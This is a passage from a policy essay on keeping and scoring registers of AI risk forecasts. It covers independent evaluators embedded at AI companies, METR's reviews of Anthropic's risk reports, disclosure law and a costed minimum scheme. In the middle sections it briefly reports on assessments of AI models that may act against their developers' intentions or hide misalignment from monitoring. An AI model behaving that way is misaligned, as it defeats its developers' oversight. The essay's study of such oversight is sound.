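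A legislature's audit office is more independent of the minister. The US Government Accountability Office, for example, works for Congress and publishes most of its reports. Its head serves a 15-year term, and the president can't dismiss him. The office can demand records from most agencies, but it can't sue to get records the president designates as foreign intelligence, so it might never see forecasts like Rao's. It also serves the legislators who ask for its reports, and some of them would want to use the advisers' worst forecasts against the minister.

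The government's AI institute understands the questions best, but Okafor works there, so it would be scoring its own forecasts, and the minister sets its budget. It would be more useful repeating tests to settle other people's forecasts. A nonprofit evaluator would also be scoring its own forecasts. METR, for example, advises companies and governments on AI risk, so its forecasts belong in the register and someone else should keep the register.

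University researchers with security clearances have the statistical skill to score the advice and usually have no stake in it. Stastny and Lehner showed that research on classified forecasts is possible when they studied 41 American reports. But researchers have no right to demand documents. The government can also withdraw their clearances, and it normally reviews their work before publication.

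| Candidate | Access to the advice | Independent of advisers | Independent of client | Can publish | Can settle disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence ombuds | Good | Poor | Poor | No | Good, since arbitration is part of the job |
| Inspector general | Good | Fair | Fair | Mostly | Fair |
| Audit office | Good, except for intelligence | Good | Good | Yes | Fair |
| Government AI institute | Good on AI models | Poor | Poor | If the minister agrees | Good on technical tests |
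| Nonprofit evaluator | By contract | Poor | Fair | By contract | Good on technical tests |
| Cleared university team | By permission | Good | Fair | After review | Good |

It is probably best to divide the job between the audit office and a university team. The audit office would employ the registrar, hold the register and publish the yearly report, and the university team would set the baselines and calculate the scores. Appeals would go to someone the advisers and the minister had both accepted beforehand, such as a retired judge. For intelligence advice, an inspector general could hold a separate register until the legislature gives its auditors access to that advice.

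Suppose the health ministry's incident list shows that a hospital cancelled operations for three days. An attack took its computers down for one day, and managers kept them off for two more as a precaution. Rao says this counts as the event he forecast, but the registrar disagrees. The judge would receive the wording of the question and the hospital's log, without Rao's name or his 65% forecast. The judge's decision should go into the register as a precedent, since other hospitals will take the same precaution.

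### Evaluators inside the companies

Advice to AI companies is harder to obtain. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers, but elsewhere outsiders mostly see such advice under contracts that the companies largely write.

These contracts changed quickly during 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR first sent the companies private reports, and the companies approved any non-public information that went into the public version.

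In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of its internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic calls this "employee-like access" and promises that METR will publish its results (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto the reports, but it can require narrow redactions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

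In November, OpenAI announced its own arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It covers METR, Apollo Research and two groups that study what happens inside AI models, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

| Arrangement in 2026 | What the evaluators see | What the company can do before publication |
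|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company pilot, February to March | The most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning | Approve or refuse the release of non-public information |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claims, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto or redact |
| METR's review of Anthropic's claims on automated research, November | The private risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information, which METR may then disclose |
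| METR staff inside Anthropic, from October | Roughly what an employee sees | Require narrow redactions |
| Four groups inside OpenAI, from November | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Removing the company's veto matters a great deal for scoring, because a company that can block a whole report can keep its worst results out of the record, just as an adviser can by choosing which forecasts to submit. Redactions do less damage if readers know about them. In the November review, METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also applied criteria for judging redactions, including their scope and justification, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). A scoring contract could let the company redact a question but never the average score. Delays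 are a smaller problem, since a score needs years of forecasts anyway, but the contract should limit them.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports similar doubts about the independence of AI evaluators in general, and doubts about their science.

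Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its October terms, which address part of the complaint. Money also seems less of a constraint than it was, since METR's *Updates* list commitments of about $71 million in six months. Gyges's point about authority still holds. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Ending the arrangement would embarrass Anthropic, because it has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but that is a weaker restraint than a law.

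Who pays the evaluators is a separate problem. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Yet it is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better but says neither exists yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

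A record of accurate forecasts would help an evaluator stand up to a paying client, provided the company does not also pay the scorer directly. A levy on all large developers, in proportion to their revenue, would let a scoring body displease any one of them without losing its income.

### What METR checked

The closest thing so far to an outside check on a confidential judgment of AI risk is Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) was low. The three METR researchers read the internal version of Anthropic's report.

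METR's reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that METR's own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review under the older terms, but it asked for no redactions, and METR made only minor changes that didn't affect its conclusions.

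METR tested the reasoning behind a risk judgment, much as ODNI's reviewers grade intelligence reports against written standards. It didn't check how often Anthropic's earlier judgments had proved right, and there was no record of forecasts.

Checking the reasoning can catch errors that a score would miss. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. That evidence included a survey of too few people, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Later evidence, such as METR's own evaluations of the model, persuaded it. A Brier score would have given Anthropic credit for a conclusion it hadn't properly supported. This is another reason to hold advisers accountable for both accuracy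 and reasoning, as the hybrid rule in the IARPA tournament did.

Scoring would also have exposed vague wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour "very unlikely", and supports this with claims that are only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". On the American intelligence scale, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, which would be an alarming chance of severe misalignment. Anthropic presumably meant something smaller, but a reader can't tell how much. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, as Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, and she thinks talk of "auditing" them is premature. Stating a probability would be one of the easier ways to start fixing this.

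This claim could be scored without waiting for a catastrophe. If Anthropic archived the July models, better tests might show in 2028 whether one of them had been hiding something. A discovery would settle the question, but finding nothing might only mean that the tests were still too weak.

The November review shows how much difference a number can make. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high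 than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator.

A reader of the public version might have been 95% sure that the factor was below 2, and a reader of the private one perhaps 60% sure. If better measurements later put it above 2, the first reader's Brier score would be 0.90 and the second's 0.36. If a registrar had asked Anthropic for a probability, everyone with access would have known which reader was closer to the company's real view. The registrar would also have needed a dated copy of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, because the company changed it between the two reports.

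### What the law lets a scoring body disclose

Much government advice starts out secret, and the law limits what a scoring body can reveal about it. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records. It has nine exemptions, four of which probably cover most AI risk advice. The examples assume that the panel works in Washington.

| Exemption | What an agency may withhold | Example |
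|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified national security information | Rao's forecast about a foreign hacking group |
| 3 | Information that another statute keeps secret | The intelligence sources behind that forecast |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information from outside the government | A developer's test results in a report by Lindqvist |
| 5 | Internal advice given before a decision | Okafor's memo on the testing law |

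Exemption 5 stops protecting such deliberations after 25 years. It also protects outside advisers less reliably. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that it didn't cover letters to the Interior Department from Native American tribes that had their own claims to the water under discussion. An evaluator whose customers want a particular decision might be in a similar position.

An agency can usually choose to release material covered by Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), so a cabinet secretary could publish a panel's average score without a new law. Classified forecasts would have to be declassified first. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' confidential business information without legal authority, so developers should agree in writing to the publication of aggregate scores. FOIA covers only existing records, so nobody can use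 it to make an agency calculate a Brier score. It also doesn't apply to Congress or the president's closest advisers.

A second American law, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, covers groups with outside members that the president or an agency sets up or uses for advice. Such a committee needs a charter and a balanced membership, and it must generally meet in public and make its papers available, subject to the FOIA exemptions. One person giving his own opinion isn't a committee, so Haddad's phone calls would fall outside the law. The act also excludes the CIA's committees and groups made up entirely of federal employees. The most formal advice therefore gets the most scrutiny, and an official who wants privacy can consult several people separately. A scoring scheme should avoid this gap by covering all advice on a listed decision, however the adviser gives it.

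The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. Under Article 68, its members must be independent of AI developers, take no instructions from anyone, keep what they learn confidential, and publish a declaration of their interests. Article 90 lets the panel send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give facts and reasons, but the article doesn't require a probability or a later check of whether the panel was right.

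Alerts could be scored if each one included a probability and a deadline. Article 78 requires everyone who applies the act to protect trade secrets, source code and public security. That probably allows publishing an average score over many alerts, but not over two or three.

California has perhaps the most promising arrangement, although its law, SB 53, doesn't mention scoring. Developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days. The office could therefore privately compare the companies' risk judgments with much of what went wrong, without asking them for anything new. From 2027 it must publish a yearly report on the incidents,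 with the details anonymised and combined, but the law doesn't require a similar report on the risk assessments.

SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception should protect an honest forecast that proves wrong. Lawyers will still worry that a judge could order a company to produce the register, which would give the court a list of the company's misjudgments. American law addresses a similar fear in aviation by barring parties to damages suits from using National Transportation Safety Board accident reports as evidence. A legislature could give scores the same protection and leave the original memos open to the courts, as they are now.

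### A minimum scheme

The smallest version of the scheme worth having needs ten parts. They are listed in the order the minister's government should introduce them, because later parts depend on earlier ones.

1. A written mandate names the advisers, the decisions covered and the organisation that holds the register. It runs for five years, so that a minister can't end it after one embarrassing report.
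2. A registrar outside the ministry turns advice on those decisions into forecasts, and the adviser chooses each probability.
3. The registrar writes a baseline beside every forecast and publishes a fingerprint of the register each evening.
4. Every three months, an auditor compares the register with the minister's diary and phone log.
5. Two people who haven't seen the probabilities settle each outcome, and a judge hears appeals.
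6. Every six months, advisers and the minister receive the scores in private.
7. Once a year, an outside reviewer reads a sample of the original memos and reports on the reasoning.
8. An oversight committee sees the scores and may read the questions.
9. The scoring body publishes a yearly report on the whole panel, including how many forecasts were void, refused or redacted.
10. Five years after settlement, it opens each forecast with the adviser's name, except those that are still dangerous.

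The first four parts should run for about six months before anyone calculates a score, because advisers need practice stating probabilities and the registrar needs practice drafting questions. Parts five to seven can start in the second half of the first year. The committee should see a full year of results before the public sees any, to allow time to find bad questions and clerical mistakes. If the private stages fail, the government should fix them before it publishes anything.

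A panel of five that makes 180 forecasts a year needs few staff. The budget below assumes £110,000 for a full-time post, including overheads, and £800 a day for an outside expert.

| Item | Time each year | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar and deputy | One full-time post between them | £110,000 |
| Statistician | One day a week | £22,000 |
| Two people to settle outcomes | 24 days in all | £19,000 |
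| Appeals judge | 5 days | £4,000 |
| Auditor and reviewer of memos | 12 days | £10,000 |
| Secure storage, software and vetting | | £50,000 |
| Total | | £215,000 |

That comes to about £1,200 a forecast, much less than the cost of a hospital backup system or a law on AI testing. Evaluation itself also costs far more. METR (2025) estimated that it could use about $5 million in 2026 for each of its main lines of work, one of which is risk assessment, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Security is the least certain cost. A register of what advisers fear most would attract spies, and even careful organisations make mistakes. In 2026, thieves stole a METR access key for public AI models, and attackers later tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by accident. METR (2026) believes they got nothing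 sensitive, but calls both incidents near-misses. The registrar should keep the texts on a computer with no network connection and put only the fingerprints online.

A scheme like this could fail quietly, with the yearly report still coming out on time. The auditor should watch for these signs.

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More than a tenth of forecasts end up void | Poor drafting, or sources that developers control | Have a second person test each question before the adviser answers it |
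| Calls and meetings with no entry, in two audits running | The minister or an adviser is avoiding the register | Report the number to the oversight committee |
| Refusals to give a number double in a year | Advisers fear the scores | Interview them in confidence, and postpone any wider publication |
| The minister hasn't opened two sets of scores in a row | She doesn't find them useful, or doesn't like them | Ask her which decisions she would want a record for |
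| Good advisers leave and mention the scheme | The audience is too wide or the workload too heavy | Cut the number of questions first, then the audience |

The thresholds are judgment calls. A tenth is a little more than the share of questions Metaculus has had to annul. If the scheme still shows several of these signs after two years of repairs, the government should stop publishing and go back to a private register.

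An AI company could start with a smaller scheme. Each time Anthropic writes a risk report, it and METR could separately give a university team sealed probabilities to hold for the same ten questions. The questions would all resolve before the next report. Two reports a year would produce 20 questions a year, enough to identify a very bad forecaster in about a year and a half. On the first day, Anthropic and METR could open both sets of forecasts and see where they disagreed.
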